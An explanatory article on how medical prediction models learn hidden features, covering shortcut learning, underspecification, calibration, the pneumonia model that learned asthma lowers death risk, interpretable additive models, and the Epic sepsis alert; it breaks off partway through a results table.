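# Medical diagnosis and prediction models and the hidden features they rely on

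## How a model learns its own features from health data

A medical prediction model is a mathematical function that uses a patient's data to estimate, usually as a probability, whether the patient has a certain disease, will develop it, will get worse, or will do well on a treatment. Doctors have used simple versions for decades. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of rules for reporting such models, lists the Framingham score for heart disease and FRAX for bone fractures among the best known. It also reports at least 731 modelling studies on covid-19 in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

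Older models are mostly short equations. Many newer ones are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer sets the weights by trial and correction on data from past patients. The people who build such a network can say exactly how they trained it and how often it is right, but they often cannot say which properties of the data it uses to make predictions. These properties are called features, whether a person chose them or the model learned them in training. A model is opaque when its makers cannot state which features produce its predictions, even with full access to its code and weights.

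### Four kinds of model and the data they learn from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep a joint glossary of medical measurements, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). Its categories apply equally well to models and blood tests.

A diagnostic model estimates whether a disease is present now. ADNEX, the running example of Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, estimates before surgery how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. A risk-prediction model concerns people with no apparent disease. One that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Calibration* is QRISK2, which estimates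 a person's chance of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. A prognostic model concerns people who already have the condition and forecasts its course, as IMPACT does for patients with a traumatic brain injury. (Usage varies here, as the glossary admits. Collins and colleagues call any model of a future outcome prognostic, even when the people in question are healthy.)

A therapy-response model estimates how a patient will do on a particular treatment, for example a couple's chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. Such a model can predict outcomes well without showing how much the treatment helps. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with some marker survive on a new drug, against 40 of 100 without it. If the figures on the old treatment are 50 and 30, the new drug saves ten extra patients per hundred in both groups, and the marker only identifies people who do better on either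 treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group therefore generally asks for a comparison with a control treatment, usually in a randomised trial, before anyone claims that a marker predicts a treatment's effect.

Any of these models can learn from records, images or signals. Records are dated lists of diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory values. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* presents Delphi-2M, which estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses. Its developers trained it on 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and tested it on 1.9 million Danes. A model receives an image as a grid of numbers, and a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers. A signal is a measurement repeated many times a second, such as the heart's voltage in an electrocardiogram.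 SleepFM, the subject of *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, learned from more than 585,000 hours of overnight sleep recordings from about 65,000 people. It predicts 130 conditions from a single night, including dementia and heart failure, without anyone having specified which features of brain waves and breathing to use.

### Features that people choose and features that training produces

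With a conventional heart-risk calculator, somebody did decide. Most such calculators, according to Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, combine some of a short list of quantities: age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index, glucose and cholesterol. The calculation has roughly this form:

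score = w1 × age + w2 × blood pressure + w3 × smoker + …

A fixed formula then turns the score into a probability. People chose the inputs and set the weights by hand or, more often, fitted them to data from past patients and published the result. Each weight applies to a named quantity, so a cardiologist can look up how much smoking adds to the score and object if the figure seems wrong.

Researchers long analysed images by measuring features that an expert suspected mattered, such as the width or twisting of the blood vessels in the eye, and putting the measurements into an equation. A deep learning network takes in the raw pixels instead. Its first layer forms many weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, and each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before. In the chest X-ray network that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) studied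 in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the next-to-last layer holds 1,024 numbers, and the last layer combines these, with weights, into a probability for each disease. Those 1,024 numbers contain whatever the network has extracted from the X-ray, but none of them is labelled. Collins and colleagues write that with machine learning, "sometimes even the predictors used remain unclear".

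### Training by small corrections

Poplin and colleagues give a plain account of how training goes. All the weights start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. The computer runs one image through the network, compares the output with the known label for that image (smoker or non-smoker, say), and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction makes the error on that image smaller. Then it moves on to the next image. For a single weight w the rule is:

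new w = old w − rate × (change in the error per unit change in w)

The learning rate is small, so no single patient changes the weights much. The network that Poplin and colleagues trained on retinal photographs had 22 million weights, enough to fit quirks of the training patients instead of patterns that hold for other patients. They therefore held some images back from training and stopped once the network's performance on those images no longer improved.

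Under the training rule, a change that lowers the error counts the same whether it picks up the edge of a tumour or the make of the scanner. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a model trained this way learns any feature that is enough to tell the categories apart in the given dataset.

The makers of a neural network cannot tell which features it uses just by reading its code or its weights. In an ordinary program, they could read the rule a programmer wrote. A neural network's code sets the number of layers and the procedure for correcting the weights, and much the same code will produce a detector of skin cancer or of dog breeds, depending on the pictures used to train it. Whatever the network learned about disease is in its weights, which are millions of unlabelled decimals that each contribute a little to many predictions.

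It gets worse, because one feature is usually spread over many weights, and one weight serves many features. A toy case shows how this defeats inspection. Let d be the amount of fluid visible on a chest X-ray, and let s be the patient's sex, coded as +1 or −1. Suppose the network computes two internal values:

h1 = d + s and h2 = d − s

The values h1 and h2 each combine fluid and sex. When the last layer adds them, the sex terms cancel and leave 2d, so the prediction depends on fluid alone. Someone who examined h1 and h2 separately would find that both vary with the patient's sex and might well conclude, wrongly, that sex drives the prediction. The algebra takes one line for two values, but nobody can do it by eye for 1,024 values with layers of non-linear functions beneath them.

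### Two inputs that always agree

Even if the weights were few enough to read, accuracy would not determine which features the model learns in training.

Take a model of skin cancer with two yes/no inputs. The first, x1, is 1 if a mole has an irregular border and 0 if not. The second, x2, is 1 if there is a pen mark on the skin beside it. In the training data the two always agree: every patient with cancer has both, and every healthy patient has neither. The model calls a patient ill when

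w1·x1 + w2·x2 > 1

With the weights (2, 0), an ill patient scores 2 and a healthy one scores 0. The weights (0, 2) give the same scores. One model uses the border and the other uses the pen mark, and both have a training accuracy of 100%.

When two inputs always agree, the weights a model learns for them depend on their random starting values. Suppose the target score is 2 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weights start at (1, −1). The first ill patient has both inputs equal to 1 and scores 0, which is 2 too low, so both weights increase by 0.1 × 2, to (1.2, −0.8). The next ill patient scores 0.4, which is 1.6 too low, and the weights increase to (1.36, −0.64). They end at (2, 0). If they had started at (−1, 1), the same patients in the same order would have taken them to (0, 2). Every correction changes both weights by the same amount, so the data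 determine only their sum, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

A new hospital now uses both models. An irregular border still indicates cancer there, but staff mark the skin for reasons unrelated to cancer, so x2 is equally likely to take either value.

| Border (x1) | Pen mark (x2) | Patient | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill | 2, ill | 2, ill |
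| 1 | 0 | ill | 2, ill | 0, healthy |
| 0 | 1 | healthy | 0, healthy | 2, ill |
| 0 | 0 | healthy | 0, healthy | 0, healthy |

The model that relies on the border stays at 100% accuracy, while the one that relies on the pen mark drops to 50%, no better than guessing. Testing on new patients from the old hospital would not have revealed this problem, because the border and the pen mark agree in those patients too.

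D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification and found it in realistic medical systems. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, identical except for the random start of the last stage of training. The ten performed about equally well on the standard test, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. For two of the networks, the researchers also compared the estimated risks with how often patients had the disease. The two networks' estimates matched the actual rates about equally well on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed in accuracy on the fifth. The new-camera test was small (287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test), and the differences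 were far smaller than a fall from 100% to 50%. Still, only the random start could have caused them.

The same paper includes an example closer to x1 and x2. Polygenic scores estimate a trait by adding up weighted gene variants, and many variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection from the clusters of near-interchangeable variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants but varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and performance in the two groups was only weakly correlated (the rank correlation was 0.135). Every input to these scores is named and every weight is visible, so a fully readable model can have this problem too, though its makers can at least list the inputs that might be responsible.

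*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes a consequence for published comparisons of medical imaging models. If two training runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant margin, a significant advantage of one model over another is weaker evidence than it looks.

The pen mark in the example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when circumstances change. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the frame, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify by position. A rule based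 on shape would have done just as well on the first test, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

In these examples the shortcut and the intended feature predict equally well. In medicine the shortcut can be the better predictor, which is a harder problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion network that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may have based that judgement on things the photograph does not show, so the most accurate possible model on those photographs has to use the ink. Training from a different random start or on more photographs from the same clinics would not help. The ink would be missing when the model is used, because the model is supposed to make its prediction before the doctor has judged the lesion.

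### AUC, calibration and external validation

The usual measure of a medical model is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.0. When Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 had a benign one, which makes 199,640 pairs of one woman from each group. The AUC was 0.91, so the model gave the higher score to the woman with the malignant tumour in about 182,000 of those pairs. For the pen-mark model above, the AUC falls from 1.0 at the old hospital to 0.5 at the new one.

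The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUC, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then get a risk below 1% and advice against extensive surgery. The division would ruin the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its estimated risks match how often the disease occurs: among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have or develop the disease. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues illustrates why calibration matters with a validation study of two heart-risk models on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would flag 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74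 for treatment, and QRISK2 would flag 110.

Both measures describe a model on one particular set of patients, so it matters where those patients come from. External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times that supplied none of its training data. ADNEX was developed on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012 and tested on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Such a test can expose a shortcut, but only if the new setting breaks the link between the shortcut and the disease. If the second hospital also marks suspicious moles, the pen-mark model will pass again. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

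### Encoded, relied on, and a cause or sign of disease

The suspicion that a chest X-ray network uses a patient's sex to detect disease raises three separate questions, and researchers have sometimes mistaken an answer to one for an answer to another.

To test whether a trained network encodes a patient's sex, researchers commonly freeze the network, remove its last layer, and train a new one to predict sex from the 1,024 numbers that the old layer received. Glocker and colleagues did this with a disease-detection network and got an AUC above 0.90. They also got an AUC above 0.90 with a network that other researchers had trained only on everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights predicted sex clearly better than chance. Sex leaves such a broad trace in a chest X-ray that almost any transformation of the image preserves it. Recovering sex from a network's internal values is therefore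 not evidence that the network learned to detect it.

A model relies on a piece of information if removing that information changes its prediction. In the toy case with h1 and h2, the model encodes sex perfectly (subtracting one value from the other gives 2s) but does not rely on it at all. Glocker and colleagues liken the read-out test to a diagnostic test that catches every true case and raises an unknown number of false alarms, because a network must encode any information it relies on but can also encode a great deal that it never uses. To show reliance, researchers have to remove the information from the internal values, or alter the image itself, and check whether the prediction changes.

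Heat maps are a popular way to try to find out what a model relies on without intervening. A heat map (also called a saliency map or attention map) marks the parts of an image said to have influenced a prediction. It shows at most a location, so a bright patch over a mole could stand for the border, the colour or the ink. The map may also come from a different model than the one whose accuracy the paper reports. Poplin and colleagues made theirs with separate, smaller and less powerful networks. Researchers have had to test separately whether such maps mark the right places at all.

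A feature that predicts a disease may be a cause of it, a sign of it, or neither. Smoking is a cause of heart attacks, and fluid around the lung is a sign of illness. When a feature is neither, the reason is often a confounder, a third factor linked to both the input and the outcome that makes them appear directly connected. Grey hair predicts heart attacks because age brings on both. A model that relied on grey hair could have a good AUC and good calibration, and it might pass external validation in many countries, since people go grey with age everywhere. Its predictions would get worse in a population where many people dye their hair, and only then would grey hair count as a shortcut. Accuracy measures can't distinguish a feature like grey hair from one like smoking, but the difference matters when someone uses the model to decide what to change. Dyeing a patient's hair would lower the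 estimated risk but not the actual risk, whereas giving up smoking would lower both.

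## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

American hospitals admitted more than 900,000 people with pneumonia in 1987. Some could have taken antibiotics at home instead, which is more comfortable and far cheaper. In the 1990s a project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify these patients. A model would use what a doctor knows when a patient arrives to estimate the risk of death, and patients with a very low risk could go home. One of the project's models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma was a named input and the pattern was in the data, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent home people who badly needed care.

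### Eight models with nearly the same accuracy

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They had records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. From more than 250 recorded items, clinical experts chose 46 inputs covering age, sex, other illnesses (including asthma), vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

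The eight models included logistic regression (a weighted sum, standard in medical statistics), a neural network with about 600 weights, and a program that wrote if-then rules. Each model selected a given share of the patients as likely to survive, and the researchers counted how many of those patients died. At a share of about 30%, fewer than 1.5% of the selected patients died, with every model. At every share from 10% to 60%, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need some 450,000 patients, on average, to show that one of the other models differed from logistic regression.

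*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the rules worked. A typical rule predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5. One program generated a large set of such rules, and a second chose among them based on how much worse it is to reassure a patient who then dies than to raise a needless alarm. With that ratio set at 30 to 1, the chosen rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group. Of those, 15 died, or about 1%, which was the rate the project's doctors had asked for.

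### A true pattern and a dangerous guide

Twenty years later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that one of the rule program's rules stated that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana had worked on the original comparison. Neither of the 1990s papers prints the rule, so the evidence for it is this later account, but Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients.

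Their explanation is that doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The paper gives no figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that 20 of every 100 asthma patients with pneumonia would die at home, but only 5 die in intensive care, and that 11 of every 100 other patients die on ordinary wards. Everyone in the database was in hospital, so the data contain 5 deaths per 100 patients with asthma and 11 per 100 without. A model trained on these data ranks the asthma patients among the safest to send home. If the hospital sends them home, 20 in 100 of them die.

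Treatment is the confounder, since it is linked to both asthma and survival, though many statisticians would call it a mediator because asthma leads to the treatment. The model correctly estimates who dies under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know who would die without that care.

Cooper and colleagues recognized the general problem in 1997, when they wrote that their approach relied on the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide ideal data, but they ruled it out as unethical. Testing on more inpatients doesn't help, because the asthma rule makes predictions more accurate at any hospital that rushes its asthma patients to intensive care.

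### Why the team gave up the neural network

Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rules contained the asthma pattern, the neural network had certainly learned it too from the same data. They could have repaired that fault by removing the asthma input, retraining the network without asthma patients, or relabelling those patients as deaths. But they worried about faults that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk, and the network's predictions might then have led doctors to send them home. With 600 unlabelled weights, there was no practical way to check. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the pattern was a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

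Choosing a readable model over the neural network probably lost less accuracy than it appears from the story. Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead in AUC over logistic regression at about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients, and at 0.86 against 0.77 on a second dataset. The second pair of figures comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data on 2,287 patients, some treated at home, to predict death or severe complications. The best network had an AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had reached 0.828 when the team trained it on 1,200 patients instead of 1,601, so something had gone wrong with the larger run, possibly in the selection of variables. The if-then rules, which people could read, scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network.

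In the 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice in US emergency departments would save almost $1.5 billion a year, and they looked forward to using such models once hospitals had electronic records. The estimate assumes that the patients the network would send home would do as well there as they actually did, though 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues list this assumption, which fails for patients with asthma, and call their results preliminary.

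In *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the 14,199 inpatients to derive a readable rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. They validated it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the 2,287 patients of the second dataset. The MSD Manual's *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* prints the rule as a table of points. Low sodium adds 20 points and low blood oxygen adds 10, and the table recommends home treatment for totals up to 90. According to a footnote, many clinicians admit any patient with low oxygen, whatever the total. Doctors can easily disagree with the score because the table shows how few points it gives low oxygen.

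### One curve for each input

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data in 2015 with a type of model meant to be both accurate and readable, the generalized additive model. It works with the log-odds of death, which is log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p:

log-odds of death = b + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(temperature) + … + g1(age, cancer) + …

Here b is a baseline, each f is a curve for one input, and each g is a surface for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs, in which every f is a straight line. In the additive model, a curve can take any shape, and the program builds it by adding up many small steps. The program fits the 46 single curves first, then searches the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs for combinations that improve on the curves' fit. It kept ten pairs for the pneumonia model, which fits on a few pages of graphs.

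A clinician reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to risk on the vertical one. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 or more. If the baseline risk is 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds, an 86-year-old with a fever that adds 1 and average contributions from everything else has a total of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30%.

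The asthma "curve" has only two points, and the one for patients with asthma is lower. An expert can edit the model directly by deleting the curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting a curve does not bias the predictions overall, because the program centres each one so that its average contribution over the training patients is zero.

The graphs also showed patterns that nobody was looking for, so the worry about undiscovered patterns was reasonable. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database contained no heart rates in that range. It recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had that value.

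People can miss problems even in a model they can read. The 1990s team could read its rules and regression equation but missed both of the newly found suspicious patterns. Someone has to look at each curve and know enough medicine to find it strange. Asthma was an easy case, but the age curve is harder to interpret. It has a small jump at 86, which could reflect doctors treating the very old differently or could be an accident of the training data, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell which.

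### What editing a curve cannot repair

Deleting the asthma curve amounts to assuming that asthma has no effect on the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues believe that asthma patients outside hospital are at much higher risk, so the curve should go up. But nobody in the database was treated at home, so whoever redraws the curve can't estimate the increase from the data and has to choose it themselves.

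Correlated inputs cause a second problem. The database also records wheezing. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every asthma patient wheezes and nobody else does, and that intensive care lowers their log-odds of death by 0.6. As with the border and the pen mark in the skin-cancer example, the data determine only the sum of the two contributions:

| Asthma curve | Wheezing curve | Total before editing | Total after deleting the asthma curve |
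|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

All three models make the same predictions before the edit. The edit fixes the first model and half fixes the second, but the third, whose asthma graph looked harmless from the start, still underestimates the risk for asthma patients. Real inputs overlap less neatly, so some ways of dividing a pattern between curves fit the data better than others, but part of the pattern can still end up in the wrong curve.

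Removing the asthma input and retraining would be worse, because the model would then assign the full −0.6 to wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves shift in this way whenever someone adds or removes a correlated input and retrains the model. It is safer to keep the suspect input during training and edit its curve afterward, so that the curve can first absorb as much of the pattern as possible. An editor who corrects the asthma curve should still check wheezing, chronic lung disease and any pair that involves them.

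### Rudin's argument for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a general rule from this kind of experience. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a prediction can seriously affect someone's life, developers should build a model that is readable from the start. The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a second, simpler model to explain it. She objects that the second model can't match the first completely, since if it did, nobody would need the first. It may also reach the same predictions from different inputs. For example, if the first model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, the second could use race instead, because race is correlated with both.

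Rudin disputes developers' usual answer that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data made up of meaningful, named quantities. On a limited dataset, many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one simple enough to read. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues worried about, but here it is useful, because when models perform about equally well on the data, people are free to choose the readable one. The argument gives a reason to look for such a model but doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin concedes that finding it can take a lot of computation and expert time.

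Caruana and colleagues' tests on patient records support Rudin's argument. Besides studying pneumonia, the researchers predicted which of 296,724 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The two opaque models in their comparison each combine many decision trees.

| Model | Readable | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
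| Additive model, curves only | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model, curves and pairs | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences among the pneumonia models are too small for their exact order to mean much. But the readable models were not visibly less accurate on either task, and the second task, predicting readmission, had almost 200,000 training patients. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes the accuracy of the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model from Microsoft Research, as comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. This is a general judgement with references to earlier work, so it is weaker evidence about patient records than the readmission test.

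It is less clear whether the readmission model is readable, since it has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues do not go through it as they did the pneumonia model. They show the six terms that add most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, these include 19 hospital stays in the past year. A doctor can check such a list for one patient, but nobody is likely to inspect 4,000 graphs to find another misleading pattern like the one with asthma. Rudin prefers much smaller models, arguing that people can handle only about seven things at once.

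Researchers can also translate an opaque model into a nomogram, a printed chart from which a doctor reads off a risk. The chart then replaces the model at the bedside. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) applies this method to heart transplantation. Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations no longer applies, because doctors get the prediction from the chart itself. The chart still needs its own validation, and it can inherit a pattern like the asthma one, but a doctor would have a chance of seeing it.

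### Images and signals have no ready-made inputs

An additive model needs inputs that mean the same thing for every patient, such as age or blood sodium. The pixel at a given position in a skin photograph may show a mole in one picture and healthy skin in the next, so fitting a curve for each pixel would be useless. Likewise, the voltage 3.2 seconds into a heart recording may be measured during a beat in one patient and between beats in another.

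A readable model built on expert measurements, such as the width of blood vessels, can use only what someone thought to measure. Rudin replies that a readable model might also find any hidden pattern strong enough to help an opaque one. That is plausible for a table of blood tests, where the pattern combines existing columns, but for a night of brain waves, someone would first have to define a measurement that captures the pattern.

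For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. To identify a bird, it might match the head to that of one known sparrow and the throat to that of another, then add up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The comparisons are the actual calculation, which makes them a real advance on an explanation added afterwards. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and that part is still opaque. As with a heat map, a dermatologist who saw it match a mole to a known melanoma would not know whether the border or the ink was responsible.

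## Sepsis alerts and records that reveal what doctors already suspect

Unlike images, hospital records come with ready-made inputs, and a doctor would recognise the name of almost every one. But an entry such as "white blood cell count, 4 am, normal" shows both the state of the patient's blood and that somebody was worried enough to test it in the middle of the night. Drug orders, scan requests and billing codes also depend on what staff believed at the time. A model trained on such records can predict an illness from the doctors' response to it. When it does, its predictions look accurate but give doctors little new information.

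### The hour of a blood test against its result

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how informative the second kind of fact is. They took the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year starting July 2005 and checked which patients were alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they picked one result per patient at random, along with the previous result of the same test if there was one.

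The researchers then built small additive models, with one curve per input. Every model included age, sex and race. One version added the test results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. Another added the hour and weekday of each order and the time between the two tests instead of the results. The researchers could compare these versions for 210 tests. For 36 of them, neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race alone. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the results did.

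Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. The timing of a test is informative because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night and rarely repeat a test within a day unless something worries them. For 233 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test ordered had different odds of death from those who didn't, whatever the result. Their odds were usually higher, but they were lower for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

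The 68% comes from deliberately simple models that contain no diagnoses or drugs, so it does not show that timing would dominate a fuller model. Some blood values also rise and fall naturally over the day. Still, timing clearly carries information, since timing and results together were more predictive than either alone for 127 of the 210 tests. That information is useful to a researcher studying how ill a group of patients was, but much less so to the doctor who ordered the 4 am test, and moving the test to the afternoon would not help the patient.

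The amount of data in a patient's record can itself indicate how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in the fourth class of the anaesthetists' scale of illness had five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

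### An alert built into the record

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids are associated with lower mortality, but the first signs are vague, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice them. Epic Systems built such a warning into its record software, which covers 54% of US patients according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

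The first version of the Epic sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that the company had settled on 50 inputs. They include vital signs, laboratory results, past hospital visits and medication orders.

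Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Epic trained the model to flag when doctors would submit bills for sepsis treatment. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor who helped test it, said it was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing".

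*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first prominent external validation of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

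The model flagged the other 843 sepsis cases, but doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of them. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

### How a model can echo a suspicion

In the following invented example, a patient develops sepsis over one morning.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The patient arrives with a cough | 2 |
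| 10:50 | A nurse finds the patient confused, and the doctor suspects sepsis | 2 |
| 11:00 | The doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 2 |
| 11:15 | The model recalculates, with the antibiotic order among its inputs | 9 (alert) |
| 11:55 | The patient's blood pressure falls, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 10 |

Counting all the scores before the formal onset of sepsis credits the model with a warning 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had acted 15 minutes before the alert.

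Such echoes can add up to an excellent AUC. Take an extreme model whose only input is whether anyone has ordered antibiotics. Suppose that doctors order them before the formal onset for 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis, and at some point for 10 of every 100 who do not. In a random pair with one patient from each group, the patient with sepsis has the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a tie counts as half:

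AUC = 0.72 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.85

If the same model makes its predictions before anyone has ordered antibiotics, every patient gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

The training data have a column for antibiotics and a column for sepsis, and the first predicts the second, so training gives it a large weight. The result holds for new patients from the same hospital, and it will probably hold at other hospitals too, because doctors everywhere give antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. The programmer sees only the AUC of 0.85 and can't tell from it whether a doctor had already acted. Someone would have to compare the time of each score with the time of each antibiotic order.

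A readable model does not protect against this problem. Epic could look up every weight in its regression, but a positive weight on antibiotics would not have alarmed a doctor the way the negative weight on asthma did in the pneumonia model, because patients on antibiotics really are more likely to have sepsis.

### Scoring the model before anyone has acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, made that comparison for 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then evaluated the same model three times, with an earlier cut-off each time.

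| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
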